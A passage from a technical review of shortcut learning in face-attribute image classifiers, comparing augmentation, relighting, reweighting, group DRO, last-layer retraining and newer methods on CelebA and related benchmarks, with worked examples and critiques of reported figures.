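The overall accuracies must come from real photographs, although they appear beside both sets of gaps. The original classifier's 81.3% is higher than its accuracy in any bin of generated images, so it can't be an average over those bins.

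The first two remedies nearly eliminated the gap on generated faces. They also raised accuracy on those faces to between 84% and 87%, while accuracy on real photographs fell. Both classifiers had evidently learned to classify the generator's images well, and this may account for much of the smaller gap, rather than lower sensitivity to lighting. On real photographs, their gaps were wider than the original one.

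Only the consistency term narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst bins of measured brightness, and it did so by lowering accuracy in the best bin from 84.3% to 82.7%. Accuracy in the worst bin stayed at about 78%. The gap narrowed by 1.4 points, which is also small for a single reported run. With 39,201 test photographs in ten equal bins, chance alone would produce a gap of about two points even if the classifier were equally accurate at every brightness level.

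In the table, the classifier trained on generated variants has an overall accuracy of 79.5% but an accuracy of 79.9% in its worst brightness bin. If the bins cover the whole test set, at least one of these figures is wrong, so the increase from 6.1 to 6.9 shouldn't carry much weight.

The results for skin colour were better. Paul and Burlina split the real photographs into two groups by measured skin tone:

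| Remedy for the skin-colour factor | Overall accuracy | Gap, generated faces | Gap, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Generated variants | 82.5% | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| Adversary | 80.1% | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Consistency term | 81.5% | 2.1 | 4.0 |

Here the consistency term raised accuracy in the worse group from 76.8% to 78.1% and hardly changed accuracy in the better group. The adversary produced the smallest gap, partly by lowering accuracy in the better group.

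In a final test, they used measured brightness to choose the best combination of factor and remedy. This selected generated variants of factor 2, which hadn't stood out as a lighting factor. The gap was 5.4 points and overall accuracy was 82.5%, but the appendix gives 78.9% for what should be the same combination, so this result is uncertain too.

The generator's lighting factor apparently differs from average brightness. It may combine the direction of the light with contrast or background, so a remedy for it won't necessarily help with brightness alone. The same three remedies also failed to transfer in a test on traffic signs. All three reduced the gap for the generated lighting factor, from 18.5 points to between 2.8 and 15.7, but increased the gap for measured brightness in real photographs, from 2.1 points to more than 3.

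*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) found a similar mismatch in models that rate how appealing a picture is. Xu lightened and darkened the skin in generated and real faces, then had the models score the results. One widely used model gave clearly higher scores to darkened skin in generated faces. In 210 real faces, the effect was reversed and less than a sixth as large. Sensitivity to lighting measured on generated faces therefore needs to be checked on photographs before it is used to choose a remedy.

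### Side effects on other pictures

Colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, is the most common augmentation of this kind. In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) studied its side effects using human labels of how each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures differs from typical pictures of the same object, for instance in pose, colour or darkness. They trained a ResNet-50 repeatedly with jitter of increasing strength. With stronger jitter, the network did better on dark pictures and unusual colours, and also on objects that filled more of the frame, but worse on unusual poses.

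They measured this with an error ratio, the error rate on pictures with a given property divided by the overall error rate. This ratio can rise without any additional mistakes. For example, a network might get 100 of 1,000 pictures wrong, including 10 of 50 dark ones and 40 of 500 with an unusual pose. The ratio for pose is then 8% divided by 10%, or 0.80. If jitter corrects five of the mistakes on dark pictures and changes nothing else, the overall error rate falls to 9.5% and the ratio for pose rises to 0.84. The plotted ratios for pose are all close to 0.8, so a change of this size would be visible. The experiment shows that pose accounts for a larger share of the remaining mistakes, but jitter may not have made the network worse at recognising objects in unusual poses.

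The jitter also included random conversion to grey and solarisation, which inverts the brightest pixels. Plain brightness changes might have had milder effects.

Alavi describes a side effect in which removing one shortcut can cause additional mistakes. Suppose an eyeglasses detector adds 1.5 to its score for visible frames, 1 for a bright picture and 2 for a man, and subtracts the same amounts for their opposites. A woman with glasses in a bright photograph gets 1.5 + 1 − 2 = 0.5, and the detector correctly detects the glasses. After training removes the brightness shortcut, she gets −0.5 and the detector misses them, because brightness had been compensating for the gender shortcut. For women with glasses in dark photographs, the score rises from −1.5 to −0.5, but the detector still misses the glasses.

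In bird photographs where both the background and a watermark predicted the species, randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures in which only the watermark was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group still rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and it reached 98.2% when Alavi randomised both the background and the watermark. A developer who randomises brightness in CelebA should therefore check the detector's errors on women with glasses as well as on dark pictures.

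Some attributes, such as hair colour, are judged partly by brightness. Brightening a picture can make light brown hair look blond to most people, while the label remains "not blond". Strong brightness changes are therefore much riskier when training a hair-colour classifier than an eyeglasses detector, because an eyeglasses label stays correct as long as the glasses remain visible.

### Brightness and apparent skin tone

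Changing a photograph's brightness also changes how light the person's skin looks. A common measure of skin tone, the individual typology angle (ITA), comes directly from the colour of the pixels:

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}\right)\cdot\frac{180}{\pi}$$

where $L^*$ is lightness and $b^*$ is yellowness. Higher angles mean lighter skin. Skin with a lightness of 60 and a yellowness of 18 has an angle of 29°. If the lightness drops to 55, which takes about a fifth less light, and the yellowness stays the same, the angle is 15.5°. Paul and Burlina divided their two skin-tone groups at 17°, so the same person could move from one group to the other when a cloud passed. *TrustSkin* (2025), a study of fairness in the analysis of facial expressions, lists this sensitivity to illumination among the measure's limitations.

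In the original brightness experiment, the edits made people with glasses look lighter-skinned and people without glasses look darker-skinned. A detector trained on those pictures could have used apparent skin tone as part of the shortcut. Augmentation that varies with the label has the same problem.

Independent augmentation varies apparent skin tone in both classes, which may help. *Color Invariant Skin Segmentation* (2022) reports that earlier methods for finding the skin pixels in a picture did noticeably worse on the darkest skin, but networks trained with random colour changes did not. However, finding skin is a different task from finding glasses, and this augmentation changed hue and saturation as well as brightness.

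The same edit can do more damage to one group's pictures than to another's. *Lights, Camera, Matching* reports the brightness of facial skin in police photographs of women, on a scale from 0 to 255. In pictures whose brightness values cluster around a single peak, the median was 196 for white women and 118 for Black women. Multiplying brightness by 1.3 raises the median to 255, pure white, for white women and to 153 for Black women. Forty percent of these pictures of white women were already so overexposed that at least a quarter of the skin pixels were nearly white. Darkening to 40% lowers the medians to 78 and 47, leaving less contrast between dark frames and skin for Black women. Using a moderate range of changes and checking each group's pictures for lost detail would limit both problems.

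In an audit of rating programs, Xu changed the lightness of the skin in a picture and, separately, made the same change to everything else. Scores from two of the programs fell by similar amounts in both cases, so their reaction wasn't specific to skin. The same comparison could also test whether a face-attribute classifier responds to skin tone or to light in general.

### Relighting and automatic edits

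Newer tools can change the direction of the light as well as its amount. For *POLAR* (2025), researchers photographed faces with 32 cameras while switching on 156 lamps one at a time. Because light adds up, a weighted sum of these pictures shows the face under any combination of the lamps. This method also moves the shadows, so it comes closer than a brightness edit to the condition set by Ilse and colleagues. *Light Up Your Face* (2026) presents a generative model that adds fill light to faces, and tests it on underexposed and side-lit pictures.

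Fill light could also be used to make all training pictures look alike instead of varying them. Ilse and colleagues report that setting a feature to one fixed value seems to work less well than varying it at random, because fixing it requires the software to first estimate the feature correctly in every picture.

Relighting models can lack training examples of eyeglasses. Participants in *POLAR*, for example, were told to avoid glasses, makeup and reflective accessories. A model trained only on such faces has no examples of glare on a lens or the shadow of a frame on a cheek. It might blur or erase thin frames, and a face whose frames were erased would still be labelled "glasses".

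Alavi measured the effect of such mistakes in the bird photographs by pasting in a bird of the wrong species and keeping the old label. When training randomised only the background, spoiling 5% of the edited pictures in this way lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Randomising both shortcuts made the network less sensitive to these errors, but adding a consistency term made it more sensitive. With 10% of the pictures spoiled, worst-group accuracy was 96.9% without the term and 85.9% with it. The term rewards the network for giving the same answer for the original and the spoiled copy, which the network can do by ignoring the bird.

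*Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) measured how much brightness, eyeglasses and other attributes vary among generated pictures of the same person. Large variation in an attribute didn't ensure that a face recognition network trained on the pictures would handle that attribute well.

None of these relighting projects tested whether the pictures remove a shortcut from a face-attribute classifier. The closest recent test on CelebA concerns gender and blond hair. Alavi's system looked for patterns in a classifier's mistakes, used a language model to turn them into editing instructions, and carried out the edits with an image generator. Worst-group accuracy was 42.8% with this system and 44.8% with standard training. In one of the three runs, a check on the quality of the edits rejected the direct change of gender, leaving only an edit to beards and an irrelevant one. The other two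 runs kept no edits, so the experiment provides little evidence about what accurate edits would achieve. Brightness is an easier case because a program can change it in every training picture without a generator.

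## Rebalancing the data and retraining part of the model

Choosing or weighting real photographs differently can also break the link between a nuisance factor and a label. Several methods make rare groups, such as the 1,387 blond men in CelebA's training split, count for more, either throughout training or only when retraining the network's last layer.

### Resampling and reweighting

The simplest method gives every group the same influence:

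1. Label each training picture with its group, here the combination of hair colour and gender.
2. Draw pictures so that all four groups are equally likely, or multiply each picture's loss by $n/(4n_g)$, where $n$ is the number of training pictures and $n_g$ the number in its group.
3. Train as usual.

In CelebA, the loss for a blond man is then multiplied by 29 and the loss for a non-blond woman by 0.57, so gender no longer helps to predict hair colour. In the earlier example, a woman had an 86% probability of being blond, while a man with the same hair had a 29% probability. With balanced groups, the probability is 95% for both.

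The higher probability is also a drawback. Blond people make up half of the balanced data but only 15% of the original training split, so a classifier trained on balanced groups labels too many people as blond in an ordinary collection of photos.

In the comparison by Yi and colleagues, this kind of sampling gave 85.6% accuracy on blond men. The method needs a group label for every training picture. It also stops working once the network has memorised the rare pictures, because their loss is then zero and multiplying it by 29 changes nothing. A developer could instead discard pictures until each group has 1,387, but that would leave only 3.4% of the training split.

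### Minimising the worst group's loss

Fixed weights depend on how many pictures a group has, not on how badly the network does on them. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, aims to lower the loss of whichever group is doing worst. It shifts the emphasis gradually:

1. Give each group the same weight, $q_g = 1/4$.
2. Compute the average loss $L_g$ of each group on a batch of pictures.
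3. Multiply each $q_g$ by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is a small number, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network to lower $\sum_g q_g L_g$, then return to step 2.

Suppose the losses stay at 1.2 for blond men, 0.2 for blond women, 0.05 for non-blond men and 0.10 for non-blond women. With $\eta = 0.01$, blond men have about half the total weight after 100 rounds. In real training, their loss falls as their weight rises, so their weight grows more slowly.

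Group DRO needs group labels for all training and validation pictures. On the blond-hair task, its results depended heavily on the training settings:

| Settings | Blond men, training | Blond men, test | All test pictures | Blond men, test, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, trained to the end | 100.0% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 93.4% | 86.7% | 93.5% | 37.8% |
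| Stopped early | 85.1% | 88.3% | 91.8% | 25.0% |

With the usual settings, group DRO was no better than standard training, because the network had memorised the training examples in every group and there was no group left on which it performed poorly in training. A penalty a thousand times stronger than usual, or a short training run, prevented this memorisation. Neither change improved results for blond men under standard training.

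A small group's training loss is also a poor guide to its test loss. In the Waterbirds test, with a strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points from training to test pictures in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training pictures in the group and $C$ is an adjustable constant. If $C$ is 1, this adds 0.027 for blond men and 0.004 for non-blond women. Blond men then remain the worst group until their training loss is somewhat lower than the other groups'.

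### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a network computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers produce. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, correct only this sum:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Take equal numbers of pictures from each group, preferably pictures that the network hasn't trained on.
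4. Fit a new last layer to them.

This method, also called deep feature reweighting, needs group labels only for the small balanced set. CelebA's validation split has 182 blond men, so a balanced set drawn from it contains 728 pictures, 182 from each of four groups. Parast and colleagues quote accuracies for the method of 88.3% on the worst group and 91.3% on average, close to group DRO's results.

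Retraining only the last layer can work because standard training may learn the core feature but give it too little weight relative to the shortcut. Suppose an eyeglasses network has one feature that mixes frames ($C$) and brightness ($B$), $h_1 = C + B$, and another for brightness alone, $h_2 = B$. The invented detector's score of $1.5C + B$ is then $1.5h_1 - 0.5h_2$. A new last layer can change this to $1.5h_1 - 1.5h_2$, which equals $1.5C$, and the error on the flipped set falls from 24.4% to 6.7%. If the network had only $h_1$, no weight could separate the frames from the brightness.

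Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether the core feature is there by training networks on several versions of the bird pictures. They then compared worst-group accuracy on the usual test pictures and on the same birds against plain grey:

| Training pictures | With backgrounds | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to the bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
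| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.6% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background recognised birds well once the background was removed. The raw score for a complete picture was also close to the sum of the scores for the bird and the background, which suggests that the network processed the two mostly independently. However, all four networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, so they may have had useful bird features before training on these pictures.

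A harder test used pictures with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle determined the label, and the digit matched it in 99% of the training pictures. The network got every picture in its worst group wrong. Retraining its last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to 81%, compared with 90% for a network trained without the misleading digits. When the digit matched the label in every training picture, retraining the last layer reached only 62%. A shortcut that always matches the label can therefore leave the core feature poorly represented in the earlier layers, which retraining the last layer can't fix.

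### Newer methods that need fewer group labels

Parast and colleagues fill the rare groups with generated pictures. One program outlines the hair in a photograph. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, then repaints the hair in the other colour. A filter discards edits that barely change the original classifier's output, or whose effect on the output doesn't come from the repainted area. The researchers then retrain the classifier on both the original and generated pictures.

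Worst-group accuracy rose from 42.2% to 85.8%, or to 81.7% without the filter. The filter discarded 7,439 edits of non-blond pictures, many of which showed bald people or people in hats. (One table says that the researchers selected 120,000 such pictures, but the group counts in another add up to 12,000.)

The researchers selected pictures on which the original classifier had a low loss, without using gender labels. Of the 12,000 non-blond pictures, 5,125 showed women, and repainting these produced still more blond women. If the filter discarded the same share of men and women, men would make up about 14% of the blond pictures afterwards, up from 6%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the extra weight the researchers gave to generated pictures. When they used gender labels to add 2,000 blond men and 2,000 non-blond women, worst-group accuracy was slightly higher, at 87.1%.

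*HSFM* (March 2026) alters the features that a frozen network computes from the training pictures. It takes a sample of these pictures, half of them showing blond people, and finds the 256 validation pictures of each hair colour with the highest loss. It briefly trains the last layer on the sample's features, measures the loss on those validation pictures, and shifts the sample's features in the direction that would have lowered that loss. Repeating these steps takes only minutes on one graphics processor. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 30.6% to 89.2%.

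HSFM uses gender labels only to choose its settings. But the 256 most difficult blond pictures in the validation split probably include many of the split's 182 blond men, so HSFM trains on much the same photographs as last-layer retraining does. Its lead of 0.9 points over last-layer retraining is equivalent to fewer than two of the blond men in the test split. Wrongly labelled pictures also tend to have high losses, so they could be among the difficult pictures and harm the training.

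Higher worst-group accuracy came at the expense of average accuracy in all of these methods. The last column below gives the share of "blond" answers that would be correct, calculated on the assumption that the averages cover the official test split:

| Method | Group labels used | Worst group | Average | "Blond" answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | all training and validation pictures | 88.9% | 92.9% | 65–68% |
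| Last-layer retraining | validation pictures | 88.3% | 91.3% | 60–62% |
| Generated pictures | validation pictures, for settings | 85.8% | 87.3% | about 51% |
| HSFM | validation pictures, for settings | 89.2% | 90.6% | 59–60% |

A program that always answered "not blond" would be right 86.7% of the time, almost as often as the classifier trained with generated pictures. Someone searching an archive may accept many false matches in exchange for finding nearly all the blond people in it, but someone running a system that acts on each "blond" answer may not.

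In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) use a diffusion model as the classifier. The model learns what pictures with each label look like. To classify a photograph, they add noise to it and measure the model's error in predicting that noise, once given the label "blond" and once given "not blond". They choose the label that gives the smaller error.

They argue that once a standard classifier reaches a low loss using only a shortcut, further training does little to make it learn anything else, whereas a generative model has to account for the whole picture, including the hair. The generative model reached 69.4% on CelebA's worst group without group labels, even for choosing settings, compared with 50.5% for standard training. Retraining a standard classifier with equal numbers of blond and non-blond pictures gave almost the same result, 68.9%. The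 generative model's advantage over standard training was much larger on Waterbirds, at 79.4% against 32.2%. The researchers trained all these models from scratch, so the accuracies are lower than those in the table.

### A test with eight pictures in each rare group

Delzer and Bender (April 2026) asked which corrections still work when the rare groups are tiny. They had 800 training pictures per task, including eight from each rare group, and 200 validation pictures, including two from each.

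In the smiling task, every photograph had a watermark in the lower right corner. In the version with two rare groups, the watermark was bold in 98% of the smiling photographs and faint in 98% of the others. In the version with one rare group, it was bold in only 2% of the smiling photographs and in half of the others. The blond-hair task had the same two versions, with gender in place of the watermark's boldness.

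The researchers applied five corrections to the same trained networks. Two were last-layer retraining and group DRO. The other three use techniques for explaining a network's answers:

- **P-ClArC** estimates the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the nuisance factor and removes it.
- **RR-ClArC** trains the network further, with a penalty for responding to that direction.
- **CFKD** (counterfactual knowledge distillation) generates edited pictures that change the network's answer. A teacher checks whether the true label has changed, and pictures whose label hasn't changed join the training set.

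With correct group labels for the four methods that need them, worst-group accuracies were:

| Correction | Smiling, two rare groups | Smiling, one | Blond hair, two | Blond hair, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 1.0% | 38.2% | 40.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 34.1% | 1.5% | 35.8% | 41.8% |
| Group DRO | 4.8% | 42.7% | 39.4% | 43.0% |
| P-ClArC | 27.6% | 14.3% | 38.8% | 55.8% |
| RR-ClArC | 32.6% | 65.4% | 55.8% | 66.1% |
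| CFKD | 51.2% | 84.4% | 52.1% | 67.9% |

CFKD performed best overall, and RR-ClArC was competitive on blond hair. Last-layer retraining and group DRO barely changed the blond-hair results, which stayed far below the 88% these two methods had reached with the full dataset.

Delzer and Bender tested both methods under unfavourable conditions. They retrained the last layer on 32 pictures that the network had usually already memorised, instead of on new ones, so there was almost no loss left to correct. They also started group DRO from the trained network, although developers normally use it from the start of training. On a medical task with 93 pictures per group, where the network hadn't memorised them all, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%.

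CFKD, by contrast, used a teacher network, trained on a version of the data with equal groups, in place of a human expert. The substitution is reasonable because a person can easily judge whether someone is smiling, but it means the methods being compared didn't have the same information.

To see what happens without group labels, the researchers tried to infer them by clustering heatmaps of the network's decisions. They got no usable groups for blond hair or for the smiling task with one rare group. In the blond-hair pictures, the clusters often matched background colour instead of gender, which suggests that background was also related to hair colour in this small sample.

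For the smiling task with two rare groups, only 20% of the pictures that the clustering placed in one of the rare groups belonged there. With these labels, RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy fell from 32.6% to 12.6%, while group DRO's rose from 4.8% to 40.8%. The worse labels probably did not help group DRO. The choice of settings was close to random, because accuracy on two validation pictures can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. CFKD needs no group labels, so its result stayed the same.

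Delzer and Bender list CelebA's label errors as another difficulty but didn't measure their effect. If 0.2% of non-blond men are mislabelled as blond, as assumed earlier, 134 of the 1,387 training pictures labelled as blond men would be wrong, and a random sample of eight would include at least one of them more than half the time. Methods that give rare groups more weight also amplify these errors.

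### When correcting one shortcut exposes another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, object that most tests contain only one known shortcut, and that suppressing it can increase a network's reliance on others. They built pictures of cars in which both the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, matched the type of car 95% of the time. They then measured how far accuracy fell when one or both cues were misleading:

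| Method | Labels used in training | Ordinary accuracy | Drop, background misleading | Drop, object misleading | Drop, both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 97.8% | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Equal groups by discarding pictures | background | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | background | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
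| Group DRO | both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Equal groups by discarding pictures | both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | both | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

When only the background had labels, all three methods reduced the harm from a misleading background but did worse when the object was misleading. Last-layer retraining showed the smallest change in both cases. The pattern was the same when only the object had labels.

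The larger drops are real losses of accuracy, but they don't necessarily mean that the networks relied more on the object. The background may have been compensating for the misleading object, as brightness did for gender in the earlier example of women with glasses, until the correction removed that help. If so, the drops should be the same whether only the object misleads or both cues do. For the method that discards pictures, they were 36.4 and 35.8 points, which fits this explanation well.

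Labels for both cues reduced both drops, but discarding pictures to equalise all eight groups lowered ordinary accuracy to 71.1%, because the rarest combinations made up only 0.25% of the pictures of each type of car. Li, Evtimov and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, which does not need such labels. It trains a separate last layer for each kind of edited picture, and another classifier sets the weight given to each layer. This method reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with an ordinary accuracy of 96.7%. The developer still has to know what the shortcuts are and have a way of editing each one.

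For CelebA, *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) examines seven attributes as possible shortcuts for blond hair: male, no beard, heavy makeup, lipstick, young, pale skin and big nose. It reports the gap between average and worst-group accuracy for each attribute separately. Beards, makeup and lipstick are strongly related to gender, so the gaps could partly reflect a single gender shortcut. Separating the effects of these attributes would require groups that combine several of them, such as blond women with and without makeup.

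### Groups formed by brightness

Grouping images by brightness avoids one of the main difficulties, human labelling, because a program can compute brightness from the pixels. Delzer and Bender tested artificial pictures of a small red square in which the square's brightness determined the label and the background's brightness was the shortcut. With two rare groups, worst-group accuracy was 1.8% before correction, 4.8% after last-layer retraining, 50.3% after group DRO and 88.3% after CFKD. They suggest that earlier layers may separate simple features such as brightness better than the last layer does, which would limit last-layer retraining.

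We have to infer how these methods would apply to eyeglasses and brightness in face photographs. The first problem is that brightness is continuous, so the developer has to choose bins. In the invented eyeglasses model, splitting the pictures into "dark" and "bright" at a brightness score of zero leaves some of the correlation between glasses and brightness. Among the bright pictures, those with glasses average 1.29 and those without average 0.53. A classifier can still use this difference after the developer has balanced the four groups.

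Narrower bins remove more of the correlation but leave fewer pictures in the rarest groups. The table shows the result for a linear classifier fitted by least squares, with a weight of 1.5 on the glasses throughout:

| Brightness bins | Glasses pictures in the rarest bin | Weight on brightness | Error on the flipped set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | – | 1 | 24.4% |
| Two, split at 0 | 15.9% | 0.31 | 10.3% |
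| Four, split at −1, 0 and 1 | 2.3% | 0.10 | 7.6% |

CelebA's training split has about 10,500 pictures with glasses. If brightness were related to glasses as strongly as in this model, the rarest group would have about 1,670 pictures with two brightness bins and 240 with four. Four bins look feasible, and splitting by gender as well would still leave about 50 pictures of women in that group.

Group DRO could have trouble with very dark photographs. If the frames are invisible, the loss stays high whatever the network learns, and the algorithm keeps giving those photographs more weight at the expense of the rest. Balanced sampling doesn't have this problem. For last-layer retraining, the developer could create the balanced set by setting the brightness of held-out photographs at random, and would then need no bins.

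A generative classifier wouldn't necessarily help. In the invented model, a perfect generative classifier combines frames and brightness into the same score as standard training, $1.5C + B$. Any advantage would have to come from how it learns from limited data. Li, Kumar and Pathak suggest that generative classifiers favour the features that agree with the label most consistently. Those could be clear frames rather than brightness, but in the compression experiment the most consistent feature was the compression.

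The experimenters had re-saved all the training pictures with glasses and no others, so two of the four groups were also empty and could not be resampled or reweighted. A developer would first have to create at least one of the missing groups, for example by re-saving some of the pictures without glasses.
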